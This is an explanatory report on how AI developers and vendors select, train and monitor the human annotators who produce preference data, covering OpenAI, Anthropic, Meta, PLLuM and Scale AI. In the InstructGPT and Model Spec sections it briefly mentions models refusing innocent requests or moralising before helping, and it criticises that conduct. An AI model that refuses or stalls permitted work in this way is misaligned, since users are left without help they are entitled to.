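The test distinguishes 80% candidates from 90% candidates fairly well, but it makes many mistakes. If 50 of each apply, about 11 of the weaker candidates and 40 of the stronger ones will pass. The weaker group's share falls from 50% of applicants to 22% of those who pass, and average agreement rises from 85% to 88%. If Meta had allowed a second attempt with new questions, an 80% candidate's chance of passing at least once would have risen to about 40%.

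A candidate's answers are not fully independent. Someone who has misunderstood one rule may miss every question about it, so actual scores would vary more than the table suggests.

The first row uses the rate at which OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other on summaries. If Meta's questions had been that ambiguous, most of its own team would have failed. Meta presumably either chose questions with clearer answers or accepted a very high failure rate.

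Short tests are less selective. *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of AI tutors, gave its annotators ten-question tests, and 24 of 33 crowdworkers passed. If the pass mark is eight out of ten, a candidate who answers 80% of questions correctly on average passes 68% of the time, and one who averages 90% passes 93% of the time. Someone who guesses on yes-or-no questions passes about 5% of the time. A guesser would pass about once in 59,000 attempts if the test had 31 such questions and a pass mark of 27.

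However, a harder test does not always produce better data. In *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025), a project to label the emotions in recorded speech, an easier entry test raised the pass rate from 40% to 56%, and the labels became slightly more reliable. This is weak evidence because it comes from two pilot trials on a very different task. But OpenAI saw something similar when it hired a comparison group without any screening. Those annotators agreed with one another slightly more often than the screened annotators did.

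### Competence and likeness

A high score for agreeing with the researchers can show competence or similar taste, depending on the questions. Agreement probably shows careful reading when one of two answers contains an invented quotation and the other is accurate, but it shows similar taste when both are accurate and one is warmer.

Meta's preference data contains both clear and close pairs of answers. Its annotators recorded how much better the chosen answer was, and they agreed with one another more often when the difference was large. On helpfulness pairs where they had called one answer significantly better, Meta's reward model for helpfulness predicted 81% of their choices. Where they had called the difference negligible or were unsure, it predicted 55%, little better than guessing. A developer can therefore change what its test measures by choosing different pairs, even if the pass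 mark stays the same. Clear pairs mostly test attention and reading ability, while close pairs mostly test taste.

A test that mixes questions with clear answers and matters of taste can favour candidates who share the team's tastes over more careful ones. Suppose that 21 of the 31 questions have clear answers and ten are matters of taste. A careful candidate who gets all 21 right, but has only a 50% chance of agreeing with the team on each of the other ten, has about a 38% chance of passing. A less careful candidate who shares the team's tastes, but makes a mistake on one question in ten, has an 81% chance.

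A developer could separate the two by having several researchers answer every question independently. It could then test competence with the questions they all agree on, and drop the others or score them separately. Meta collected answers from several team members before it set its third test, so it could have done this, but Touvron and colleagues do not explain what happened to the questions the team disagreed on.

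In the role that Coyne calls extension, being like the designers is part of being good at the job. OpenAI's agreement tests suit that role well, but they would be a poor way to choose people for a study of public opinion.

Even a test meant to be neutral can favor candidates who share the assessors' values. *D2VBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday value dilemmas, required annotators to have a master's degree, score at least 85 out of 100 on a closed-book exam and reach a kappa of 0.75 against expert answers on 50 samples. If there are two equally common answers, that kappa means about 88% agreement, which is close to Meta's standard, while OpenAI's 75% would be a kappa of 0.5. *D2VBench* also required "no obvious value biases". Someone has to judge who meets that condition, and people usually notice bias more easily in values they don't share.

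### Anthropic's choice to select for writing

Anthropic's 2022 project had no agreement test. Bai and colleagues guessed that workers who wrote well and had more interesting conversations with the model would also be better at judging which answers were helpful or harmful. They found it simpler and more intuitive to check workers' writing by reading a few conversations than to assess their choices. They used this check to decide which of their most prolific workers to keep, and banned a small number of people who were submitting very poor data. Chalkidis notes that, of the surveyed projects, only this one had developers who acknowledged using loose criteria in the hope of getting more diverse data.

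Anthropic did not filter workers by agreement, partly because of cost. Filtering would have produced a smaller, cleaner dataset, but Bai and colleagues hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give a comparable return on the money.

This is plausible if workers' errors are random, because random errors cancel out in a large dataset. Suppose a developer wants to detect a slight general preference, such as a liking for shorter answers. If each worker records the right choice with probability a and the wrong one otherwise, the number of comparisons needed is proportional to

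1 / (2a − 1)²

Workers who are right 80% of the time need to make about 1.8 times as many comparisons as workers who are right 90% of the time. If screening and higher pay for better workers would raise the cost per comparison by more than 80%, it is cheaper for the developer to skip screening and buy more data. But more data doesn't correct errors that most workers share, such as when Anthropic's crowdworkers favored answers with dead links.

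One of Anthropic's results gives this approach some support. On the roughly 320 comparisons that its researchers also judged, the largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. The model had learned from the crowdworkers' choices, so it may have averaged out some of their individual mistakes. But Anthropic had first trained its reward models on comparisons from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, which may account for some of the agreement. Bai and colleagues also suspected that the 320 comparisons were a poor sample.

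The researchers' taste still influenced Anthropic's selection. A worker who asked the model short, practical questions would have looked less impressive than one who discussed philosophy with it, but may have been the better judge of a recipe or a cover letter. Anthropic's reliance on so few workers is also hard to reconcile with the hope for a wise crowd.

### A recent case from Poland

PLLuM is a family of Polish language models built by a consortium of six research institutions with government funding. In *PLLuM*, Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues (2025) describe how the project selected its preference annotators, in unusual detail for a recent project. When annotation began in September 2024, about 40% of the annotators were the consortium's researchers and trained specialists, and the rest were outsiders contracted through the company KODA.AI.

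The outsiders had to complete a set of qualification tasks written by NASK, one of the six institutions:

- They rated model answers from 1 to 5 for factual accuracy, safety, fairness and quality of language.
- They corrected grammar, spelling and style in flawed answers.
- They wrote a good answer of their own where the model's was wrong or inadequate.
- They briefly explained their low ratings and their corrections.

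The project received 70 applications. It chose people for consistency with reference ratings, clear explanations and awareness of the subject.

The written explanations are a useful addition to an agreement test. Two candidates who both rate an answer 2 out of 5 get the same agreement score, even if one found a false date and the other disliked the tone. Explanations also let an assessor recognise a candidate who disagrees with the reference rating for a good reason. But someone has to read them all, which is manageable with 70 applicants but would be expensive for a vendor that recruits thousands.

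The qualification tasks did not include ranking, although about 96% of the project's 57,000 preference pairs came from rankings of four answers. Ranking came in the next stage, which the consortium's own staff also had to complete. Each annotator rated and ranked 100 gold items, then received an individual report and joined a group discussion of mistakes and difficult cases. Only those whose agreement with the experts met the project's thresholds went on to production work. Kocoń and colleagues do not say what the thresholds were, so it is impossible to tell whether this test was stricter than Meta's. It did measure agreement more precisely, because it had 100 items and Meta's had 31. For a candidate who agrees 80% of the time, the standard error is 4 percentage points with 100 items and about 7 with 31.

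PLLuM also handled sensitive material differently from OpenAI, which tested every candidate on it. The consortium gave outside annotators only neutral prompts, such as requests for factual information or help with official procedures. NASK's own annotators, who had extra training, judged everything controversial, toxic or designed to provoke a harmful answer. This protected the outside annotators from distressing text and made it less important to test them for sensitivity. It also meant that people from one institute made all the project's judgments on politically sensitive questions, where the choice of annotators probably matters most.

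### Vendors' entry tests

Vendors now run many of the entry tests for commercial work and outline them on their recruitment pages. Outlier, which Scale AI owns, asks applicants to create a profile, list their skills, prove their identity and pass a skills check. It typically requires at least undergraduate-level expertise. These pages are partly advertising, so they are better evidence of what applicants have to do than of how well the tests work.

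According to Mindrift's *Show off your skills*, the platform does not pay candidates for time spent on assessments. This saves the company money on screening but takes up applicants' time. If a test takes an hour and a quarter of candidates pass, candidates together spend four unpaid hours for each person who qualifies. Unpaid tests probably also discourage people who already have plenty of paid work, who may include some of the experts vendors most want.

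Mindrift supervises some of its assessments. Candidates who use unauthorised tools, copy answers or switch browser tabs during a supervised test fail it and usually can't retake it. These rules matter more now that chatbots can answer many test questions, because if a candidate pastes the questions into a chatbot, the score measures the chatbot's judgment instead of the candidate's.

The vendors disagree about why people fail. Mindrift says people most often fail because they know too little about the subject or try to cheat. Mercor's *How to Become an AI Trainer in 7 Easy Steps*, from 2026, says that most people fail because they miss instructions or write vaguely, not because they lack technical knowledge. Both could be right about their own tests, since an exam in organic chemistry and an exercise in applying detailed guidelines will eliminate different people. Mercor also has an interest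 in telling hesitant readers that they know enough to apply. Its guide adds that a new annotator's first tasks determine their access to better work, so selection continues after the entry test.

A test also cannot guarantee that the person who passed it will do the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training platforms, including an advertisement showing an Outlier account's dashboard. Someone who buys a qualified account can start work without taking the test. To prevent this, a platform would have to keep checking who is using the account after its owner has qualified.

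## How instructions are written, piloted and taught

Annotators who pass a screening test must then learn what a particular project counts as a better answer. Someone has to write the instructions, find out where people misread them, and teach them to annotators who may never speak to a researcher. OpenAI gave an unusually full account of how it did this for a 2020 project on summaries. Vendors now handle much of this work, and what is known about it comes from a vendor's advice, a textbook and annotators.

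### OpenAI's work on summaries

To train a model to summarise Reddit posts, OpenAI had annotators choose the better of two summaries. In earlier research on a similar task, annotators had rated a model's summaries highly, but the researchers thought them fairly poor. The annotators had tended to prefer summaries that copied text from the original.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues wanted to avoid repeating the earlier problem in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They defined a good summary as one they judged good themselves, and hired annotators because they could not make all the comparisons, an approach Coyne would call extension.

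The researchers began by comparing many summaries. They then hired a few annotators to do the same task, discussed the disagreements and drafted instructions for a larger group. The researchers agreed with one another on 65% to 80% of comparisons, depending on difficulty, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. Discussion evidently settled most disputes about particular summaries, though the researchers might still have disagreed about new ones.

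OpenAI's guidelines listed six qualities to judge in a summary, roughly in order of weight: how well it represented the post, clarity, accuracy, how well it served the post's purpose, conciseness and style. They also explained Reddit slang and gave an example comparison, showing which summary the researchers chose. OpenAI set no fixed rule for weighing one quality against another, and told annotators they would learn how to do this through practice and feedback.

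Even a rough ordering of the criteria in the guidelines can affect the model. Conciseness came fifth, and the trained models wrote longer summaries than the models they were compared with. Length explained about a third of the larger model's advantage over a version trained without human comparisons. The guidelines may have contributed to the extra length, but annotators often favour longer answers without being told to.

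OpenAI gave new annotators paid practice on a shared set of summaries. For some comparisons, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Unlike the correct answer alone, an explanation can also help an annotator judge later pairs. OpenAI paid by the hour and kept those who reached a minimum speed and agreed with the researchers often enough.

In production work, annotators first read each summary without the post and wrote down what they thought it meant. Stiennon and colleagues found that this exposed ambiguities, since someone who has read the post fills in the gaps without noticing. Annotators could ask questions and discuss difficult comparisons in a shared chat room. The researchers also held office hours and occasionally called individual annotators to talk through disagreements.

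OpenAI ran a shorter version of the cycle for a second task, in which annotators scored summaries from 1 to 7. The researchers scored a small set, wrote instructions and had a few annotators try them before bringing in the rest. They added answers to the first group's questions. For each quality, a short rubric described what deserved a 1, a 4 or a 7. Some rules were precise. For example, a summary containing even a small detail that was not in the post could score at most 5 for accuracy. The rubric for overall quality was much looser, with "terrible" at 1 and "excellent" at 7.

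Guidelines also had to change with the material. Stiennon and colleagues told annotators judging summaries of news articles to give less weight to how smoothly the sentences read, because the human-written summaries were originally bullet points and annotators would otherwise have marked them down.

People who have checked their practice answers against the researchers' choices and discussed the work in a chat room no longer give independent views, which would be a problem in a study of public opinion.

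### InstructGPT's rule for trade-offs

InstructGPT's annotators had a harder job, since they judged answers to almost any request. For the final evaluation of the model, Ouyang and colleagues asked them to consider three qualities:

- A helpful answer follows the user's intention and helps with the task. It answers the question the user meant to ask, and does not assume that "football" means American football.
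- A truthful answer is accurate and does not mislead. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, it corrects the false premise.
- A harmless answer does not cause physical, psychological or social harm to people, or damage property, the environment or important institutions.

Helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness often conflict, so the guidelines explained how to rank answers when they do. For most tasks, annotators should prefer the more truthful and harmless answer. They should prefer the more helpful one only if it is much more helpful, is only slightly less truthful or harmless, and does not concern a high-stakes matter such as a loan application, therapy, or medical or legal advice. If two answers are about equally helpful but flawed in different ways, annotators should rank the one more likely to harm the user lower, or mark a tie if they can't tell which that is. In borderline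 cases, they should ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant.

Suppose a user wants a plan for a weekend in Lisbon. Answer A sets out both days hour by hour, with tram routes and places to eat, but gives a museum's opening time as nine instead of ten. Answer B names three districts worth visiting, and everything in it is true. A is much more helpful, its mistake is small and a weekend trip is not high-stakes, so the annotator should choose A. If A's plan depended on a ferry that doesn't exist, the mistake would no longer be small, and the annotator should choose B. If the user had wanted help with a loan application, where the stakes are higher, the annotator should choose B even if A's mistake were small.

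The rule does not define "much" or "slightly", and annotators may reasonably disagree about the first case, for example if they have waited outside a closed museum themselves. But the rule gives them a shared question to judge. Without it, one person might always put accuracy first while another always rewarded effort, and the researchers would see only that their choices differed.

OpenAI put helpfulness first in the training data, so A's detailed help with the loan application could win there despite its mistake. The best-known part of InstructGPT's guidelines therefore shows how OpenAI graded the finished model, and is a poor guide to what its reward model learned. Ouyang and colleagues explain that putting truthfulness and harmlessness first in training would have raised design questions they left for later. The model would have had to refuse some requests, the right threshold for refusing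 would have varied between applications, and the model might have started refusing innocent requests.

OpenAI revised the instructions throughout the project, partly because annotators found some of them confusing. At first it asked whether an answer was "potentially harmful". This made annotators speculate too much about how someone might use the text, so OpenAI replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether the answer contained violent content, insulted a protected group or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. Annotators could answer these by reading the text, but the questions could miss harmful answers that were polite and non-violent.

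### Anthropic's and Meta's approaches

Anthropic wrote down much less in 2022 and left the meaning of "helpful" and "harmful" largely to its crowdworkers' intuition. It believed human feedback is most useful where people have complicated intuitions that they can easily express by making a choice but would struggle to turn into rules. If that is right, a detailed rule could make the data worse by replacing a good intuition with a crude definition.

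When workers define "helpful" and "harmful" for themselves, nobody can tell afterwards which definition each one used. If one worker thinks a blunt answer is helpful and another thinks it is harmful, both have followed their instructions. Anthropic had no written rule it could use to correct them, as OpenAI did when an annotator misapplied its rule.

Meta gave its Llama 2 annotators separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety, and collected comparisons for each separately. This let annotators judge responses on one criterion without weighing the other. Detailed instructions for making a bomb, for example, might be helpful but would break the safety guidelines. Meta trained a reward model on each kind of data and combined the two models' scores with a formula.

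| Project | Who defined the qualities | How conflicts between helpfulness and harm were settled |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, training data | OpenAI | Annotators put helpfulness first |
| InstructGPT, final evaluation | OpenAI | Annotators applied the trade-off rule |
| Anthropic, 2022 | Mostly the annotators | Anthropic mixed two sets of comparisons in training |
| Llama 2 | Meta | Meta combined two reward models |

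Separate guidelines make each judgment simpler, and the developer can later change the balance between helpfulness and safety without collecting new data. Meta's results suggest that its annotators applied two standards, at least to some extent. The safety reward model predicted 56% of choices about helpfulness, compared with 63% for the helpfulness model. The two were much closer on choices about safety, where the safety model predicted 65% and the helpfulness model 63%.

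Meta also left out every pair in which a safety annotator had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, on the assumption that people would prefer the safer answer. This may have removed mistakes, but it also meant that the safety labels took precedence over the annotators' preferences. In 35% of the remaining safety pairs, both answers were unsafe, and the annotator had to choose between them.

### How the design of a task changes the labels

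Besides the instructions, the wording of the question, the order of the items and the layout of the screen can also change what annotators choose.

In one of Anthropic's tasks, workers tried to provoke harmful answers, and each conversation continued from the worse answer. The data therefore contained conversations that became steadily worse and few examples of how a model should recover. Anthropic thought this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and recommended that others have annotators choose the better answer.

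The best controlled evidence comes from a different kind of labelling. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026) summarises a 2023 experiment by Eckman, Kreuter and others that tested five designs of a task on offensive language and hate speech. Depending on the design, annotators labelled 52% to 59% of items as offensive and 27% to 34% as hate speech. Across models trained on the different sets of labels, balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to items with and without the label, ranged from 77% to 80% for offensive language and from 68% to 70% for hate speech.

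Nobody in this experiment chose between two answers, so the figures do not carry over directly to preference data. But an effect of that size would matter in preference data. Suppose a new layout raised the share of annotators who preferred cautious answers from 52% to 59%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the best-fitting reward gap is ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is that share. The gap would rise from 0.08 to 0.36, and training would push the model more strongly toward caution even though nobody's opinion had changed.

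A 2024 study cited by Eckman and colleagues found that the order in which annotators see items also affects their labels. Survey researchers know that a judgment may move toward or away from the previous one. A mildly rude answer, for example, may look worse after ten polite ones than after ten abusive ones. They also know that quality may fall as people tire. The usual remedy is to give each annotator the items in a different random order, which spreads the effect across the data without removing it.

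Checking an AI's suggestion is quicker than finding an answer from scratch, but annotators who see the suggestion first may accept it too readily. In one example from Eckman and colleagues, a table lists a company's emissions as 533, and the annotator has to say whether the AI's figure of 523 is correct.

Practical advice from survey research is to test the questions on a few people first, keep definitions on the screen, and never ask about two things at once. Anthropic broke the last rule when it asked workers which answer was more "helpful and honest". A worker who finds one answer more helpful and the other more honest has no good way to reply.

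It also matters who wrote the prompt. Anthropic's and Meta's annotators wrote prompts and then judged the answers, whereas about 80% of the prompts in InstructGPT's reward model data came from customers. Lambert, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, asks whether different people should do the writing and the judging. Someone who puts an opinion into a prompt may prefer the answer that agrees with it, and the model would learn to flatter. But a separate judge has to guess what the writer wanted, and it is hard to hold a live conversation if someone else has to choose each answer. Lambert also calls interface design more of an art than a science and says the effects of small interface changes are not well studied.

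### Guidelines under a vendor contract

According to Lambert, the developer and the vendor now agree on the instructions after signing a contract. The instructions are long and cover priorities and unusual cases in detail. A typical contract for preference data might run for six weeks, with weekly deliveries. The first weeks are largely for calibration, and the developer expects to discard more of the early data than the later data. It hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week.

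Developers now pilot their instructions as part of the data purchase, partly because preference data works best when the answers come from the developer's current model or a closely related one. If a developer spent three months perfecting its guidelines, the answers it had collected for comparison could be from an outdated model by then. But on a short contract, a misunderstanding that takes two weeks to correct affects a third of the deliveries.

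Mercor's *Writing great instructions*, an undated guide for its customers, contains much of what OpenAI learned in 2020. It advises project leaders to do a few tasks themselves while writing the steps, and to expect annotators to find problems almost immediately. It recommends recording questions and rulings in a shared spreadsheet, because newcomers can't easily catch up on decisions made in a Slack channel. It also recommends numbering each version of the guidelines and recording which version applied to each task.

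Numbering versions of the instructions prevents two kinds of error. Suppose version 1.2 tells annotators to prefer short answers and version 2.0 tells them to prefer complete ones. A reviewer who checks old work against the new version will penalise people for following their instructions, and a developer that trains on both batches will give its reward model contradictory examples.

The guide also recommends telling annotators the project's purpose and how the developer will use the data, because they work better when they know the context. Katya, the Mercor annotator in Dzieza's investigation, was never told what her project was for. Her case does not show how common this is, but the customer's wish for secrecy can override the vendor's own advice.

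Mercor provides a sample rubric for grading annotators' work. Each of its nine criteria, which include accuracy, completeness and tone, describes a major error, a minor error and a perfect answer. A project can reject any task with a major error. Some rules are easy to apply, such as counting British spelling as a minor error if the project uses American English, but others depend on taste, such as the difference between "somewhat concise" and concise. Mercor warns that models pick up the stylistic preferences of the people who rank answers, so even a rule about spelling or humour can affect how the finished model writes.

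An error in the guide also supports the case for careful piloting. Its sample style guide illustrates clear and consistent language with a good answer and a bad answer about managing stress, but the two are identical, so an annotator could not learn from the example without asking for clarification.

### Published specifications as guidelines

Mercor refers its customers to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, as an example of a first-class style guide. In *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), OpenAI said it intended to use the document as guidelines for researchers and "AI trainers" working on RLHF. This directly links a public document to annotators' work, although OpenAI stated only an intention and did not explain how annotators would use the document.

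OpenAI's later descriptions give annotators no explicit role. The overview of the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* (2025) states that OpenAI trains its models to align to the document's principles. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the document's main audience as human and lists employees, users, developers, researchers and policymakers. OpenAI updated the *Model Spec* again in August 2026, and none of the main changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* concerns annotators.

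Annotators may still work from the Model Spec despite the change in wording. OpenAI's employees could turn it into project guidelines, or annotators could receive more detailed internal documents, since OpenAI acknowledges that the public text leaves out some policy distinctions. But the change makes the 2024 statement weak evidence about what annotators read in 2026.

The document is at least suitable for annotators, because OpenAI wants its rules to be specific enough that one person can write an answer and another can clearly tell whether it follows them. It illustrates the rules with pairs of good and bad answers to difficult prompts. In one example, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The good answer starts on the plan, and the bad one tells the user to address the ethics first. An annotator using InstructGPT's evaluation guidelines could have justified preferring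 the second answer, because tobacco harms people and those guidelines usually put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness.

People who judge answers can also influence the rules. In a separate project, OpenAI had participants rank four answers to each prompt, explain their choices, score existing rubrics and write their own. Each person reviewed five to 20 prompts. OpenAI then turned the results into proposed changes to the Model Spec. Written explanations are especially useful here because a ranking can show that people dislike an answer but not which rule would prevent it.

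### What US data workers report about training

In what Eckman and colleagues call common practice, annotators get a PDF and start production work immediately, with no feedback and no chance to ask questions. The project checks quality only after it has collected the data. In the better projects they describe, annotators report unclear instructions early, the project revises the instructions in response, and annotators have to pass a set of gold items before they start.

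The Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15 of them between April and July 2025 for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. Of the respondents, 26% said they were not paid for training time. The share was 56% among independent contractors and 10% among full-time employees. Just over half of all respondents said they were not paid for qualification tests.

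Unpaid training gives annotators a reason to skim the guidelines. The median wage in the survey was $15 an hour. At that wage, someone who spends three unpaid hours learning a project's rules and then gets ten hours of work earns $11.54 an hour overall. If a project ends after two days, as Katya's first one did, annotators may never make up for the time they spent reading carefully. One rater for the vendor WeLocalize said that employers "suggest" training instead of requiring it so they don't have to pay for it.

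Only 15% of respondents found their training highly effective, while 49% found it moderately effective and 36% found it ineffective. According to the report's summary, 87% are regularly given tasks for which they lack adequate training, but the detailed answers support a lower figure. This happened several times a day to 20% of respondents, several times a week to 26% and at least once a month to 37%, a total of 83%. The 87% seems to include everyone except the 13% who answered "never". Fewer than half, 46%, had the problem at least several times a week.

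The survey is better evidence that these problems exist than of how common they are. The organisers posted it on social media and circulated it through workers' networks, so people with complaints may have been more likely to answer. The Alphabet Workers Union also has an interest in the findings, and used its press release, *New Report Details Exploitative Working Conditions of U.S. Data Workers* (2025), to call on data workers to organise. Even a random sample of 160 would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points, and the figure for contractors comes from 30 to 40 people. Respondents included search raters and content moderators as well as people who judge chatbot answers.

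The interviews are more informative about what goes wrong. A worker for the vendor GlobalLogic described almost no training, a target of 97% accuracy, and guidelines that did not cover many of the answers people had to rate. A fact checker in Florida complained that instructions were revised three or four times in quick succession and guessed that poor instructions caused 75% of unusable work. That figure is only one person's impression, but the complaint fits OpenAI's experience of having to rewrite confusing instructions. OpenAI's annotators could ask the researchers questions, while many of the interviewed workers were several companies removed from the people who wrote their instructions.

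Time limits can prevent people from following good instructions. Of the respondents, 69% had to meet an average time per task, and more than half of these said it was often too short for accurate work. More than 60% had skipped tasks or passed them on for this reason. If they mostly skip long answers, the developer will collect too few judgments of them, and those will come from people who read quickly or carelessly.

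According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, Google used to encourage people rating specialised AI answers to pass them on if they lacked "critical expertise", but in late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. A rater with no medical training can still tell whether an answer about a drug is clear and well organised. But unless Google records which parts the rater understood, it can't tell a high rating for good writing from a high rating for medical accuracy.

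## How annotators are checked at work, and whether removing the weakest improves the data

Annotators who have passed a test and learned the guidelines can still start guessing when they are tired, or take shortcuts instead of reading carefully. A developer can rarely see this in its preference data, because often only one person judges each comparison, and a careless choice looks like a careful one. Developers and vendors therefore build checks into the work. The most detailed first-hand accounts, from OpenAI and Scale AI, date from 2019 and 2020. There is a clear case for removing people who guess, but OpenAI's results give little support for removing people only because they agree with the researchers less often than other annotators do.

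### Hidden gold items

In 2019 OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue stories in a cheerful or vivid style and to summarise texts. Scale AI's annotators picked the best of four texts each time. OpenAI retrained its models on the answers as they arrived, so it wanted each answer within 30 minutes, and about 5,000 answers an hour. Scale AI's *How to Label 1M Data Points/Week* (2019) explains that the company usually gave each task to several people and held back finished work until it knew more about who had done it. The deadline left no time for either, so Scale AI relied on gold items, which are tasks whose correct answers are already known.

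Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, outline the same procedure from OpenAI's side:

1. A few trusted annotators learned the task from OpenAI's instructions and example comparisons.
2. Several of them judged the same items. If almost all of them chose the same text, the item became a gold item with that answer.
3. Scale AI then admitted its wider workforce and mixed the gold items, unmarked, into their tasks.
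4. Each worker had a running confidence score, which depended on how they did on the gold items.
5. A worker whose results dipped got more gold items, and Scale AI filtered out those who kept doing badly.

Scale AI did not publish the formula behind the score, but a simple Bayesian version illustrates the principle. Suppose a careful worker gets 90% of gold items right, a guesser gets 25% right, and a new worker is equally likely to be either. Each right answer multiplies the odds that the worker is careful by 0.90/0.25, or 3.6. Each wrong answer multiplies them by 0.10/0.75, or about 0.13. Three right answers raise the probability that the worker is careful from 50% to 98%, and two wrong answers after that lower it to 45%.

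At first Scale AI served gold items at a fixed rate, and it was slow to notice when a good worker's performance fell. A worker has to do 200 tasks to answer ten gold items if one task in 20 is gold, but only 40 if one in four is.

Some bad data still got through, because OpenAI was already training on a worker's answers by the time Scale AI identified the worker as unreliable. The gold items also became easier to spot, because they used texts from the original GPT-2, while the style of the texts in the real tasks changed as the model was trained.

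Gold items chosen by consensus are clearer than the average task. Scale AI accepted this because it wanted to catch malicious or unqualified workers while leaving room for personal taste. But a worker can pass every gold item and still judge close cases badly.

In the project on vivid writing, workers could even pass without reading, because the most descriptive text was usually the longest. Anyone who always picked the longest text stayed within the permitted error rate and earned more per hour than an honest worker. Scale AI noticed because an audit found a dip in quality and the average time per task had fallen. It then added gold items in which the longest text was wrong. For example, if the longest text is right on 80% of gold items and the pass mark is 75%, a worker who always picks it passes. If the company adds enough counterexamples to lower that 80% to 50%, the same worker fails.

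Annotators in this project also favoured summaries copied from the original, and this went uncorrected. They preferred the models' summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that some annotators mainly checked for copying, a quick way to confirm that a summary is accurate. Gold items may not catch this habit, because if the trusted annotators share it, their consensus answers will favour copied summaries too.

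Scale AI also had automatic alerts that went off when agreement, speed or time per task left the expected range, and its staff audited workers who were close to the cutoff. Each day, workers judged a small sample of tasks that OpenAI's researchers had already judged, which was the most direct test of whether they were producing what OpenAI wanted.

### Shared items and drifting standards

For its 2020 project on summaries, OpenAI built its own website and dealt with annotators directly. Most comparisons went to one annotator, but 10 to 20% of each annotator's comparisons came from a pool shared with other annotators. These shared comparisons had no fixed answer. OpenAI used the agreement rates on them as a rough measure of quality and showed annotators the cases on which they had disagreed, to help them improve.

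It takes many comparisons to estimate an annotator's agreement rate from a shared pool. If an annotator does 1,000 comparisons and 15% of them are shared, only 150 can be used to measure agreement. If their true agreement rate is 73%, the standard error is 3.6 percentage points, so OpenAI could have distinguished them from an annotator with a 60% rate, but not reliably from one with a 70% rate.

OpenAI's researchers sometimes did the same comparisons as the annotators, to see how often each annotator agreed with them. Annotators had recorded their confidence in each choice on a nine-point scale. Because people use such a scale differently, OpenAI worked out the confidence level at which each annotator's choices could be expected to match the researchers' 80% of the time. It used only choices above that level to decide which of several reward models was best.

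Stiennon and colleagues also worried that standards would drift as new annotators joined and experienced ones changed their habits. To test for this, they included comparisons between an early model's summaries and human-written ones in most batches. Neither source changed over time, so a change in how often annotators chose the model's summaries would probably mean that their standards had shifted. That rate stayed roughly constant.

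This test is sensible and easy to run, but it can miss changes that cancel out. If annotators became stricter about accuracy, which counts against the model, and also about clumsy human writing, which counts in its favor, the share might not change. Small changes would also be hard to detect, because with 400 such comparisons in a batch and a share near 50%, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points.

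### Annotators who use AI

Vendors can now monitor how annotators work as well as check their answers. Mercor, for example, had Katya install monitoring software. One reason for this is that annotators may be letting a chatbot choose for them, which the checks from 2019 and 2020 would be bad at detecting.

Annotators who use a chatbot to make their comparisons will get most clear-cut gold items right. They will also raise agreement between annotators, though probably too little for anyone to notice. If 30% of annotators use the same chatbot, which always makes the same choice, and all other pairs of annotators agree 72% of the time, overall agreement rises only to about 74.5%. The developer would then be paying human rates for AI preference data that includes the chatbot's biases, while believing that it had an independent human check.

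Academic projects have published some countermeasures. In *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), a study in which people labelled posts about well-being, the researchers told participants not to use AI, blocked known AI browser agents and flagged anyone who selected and copied the text of a post. They also put three attention checks into each bundle of 30 posts, each telling the participant which label to choose, and excluded anyone who failed two of the three. These checks catch people who are not reading, but a chatbot given the post would follow the instruction and pass.

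The researchers acknowledge that no protocol can fully rule out AI use. Detection is particularly hard for preference data, because a click on answer A or B lacks the recognisable style that AI-written text can have. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), a survey of researchers who use crowdworkers, asks about suspected AI use only if their participants wrote free text. A developer has to rely on indirect signs such as copying or implausible speed, and both can mislead. For example, a conscientious annotator may copy a sentence to look up a fact.

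Some projects let annotators use AI as a tool. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a project at the company Skywork AI in which annotators could consult search engines and leading chatbots. They had to use a search engine for factual claims, and they had a language model run code. They could not leave the whole decision to a language model and remained responsible for the final judgment.

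Whether to ban annotators from using AI depends on what they are meant to provide. Running a piece of code is a better way to find out whether it works than guessing. But if the developer wants to know whether people find an answer comforting, a chatbot's opinion can't replace theirs, even if it usually predicts theirs well. A ban would be easier to explain to annotators, but for tasks that involve both facts and personal reactions, a rule that lets them look up facts but requires them to choose for themselves probably produces better data, if they follow it.

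### How often annotators and researchers agree

These are the main published agreement rates, with kappa, which here corrects for evenly spread guesses, in brackets.

| Project | Options | Two annotators | Annotator and researcher | Two researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019, cheerful stories | 4 | 38% (0.17) | 44% (0.25) | 62% (0.49) |
| OpenAI, 2019, Reddit summaries | 4 | 46% (0.28) | 38% (0.17) | 61% (0.48) |
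| OpenAI, 2020, Reddit summaries | 2 | 72% (0.44) | 77% (0.54) | 73% (0.46) |
| InstructGPT, 2022, screened annotators | 2 | 72.6% (0.45) | – | – |
| InstructGPT, 2022, unscreened annotators | 2 | 77.3% (0.55) | – | – |
| Anthropic, 2022 | 2 | – | 63% (0.26) | – |

For the 2019 figures, five annotators judged each item, and two of the researchers then judged 100 of those items for each task. The paper's main text gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between researchers and annotators, but its appendix gives them as the agreement between pairs of annotators. The table follows the appendix, which contains the detailed results. In both versions, annotators agreed with the researchers far less often than the researchers agreed with each other.

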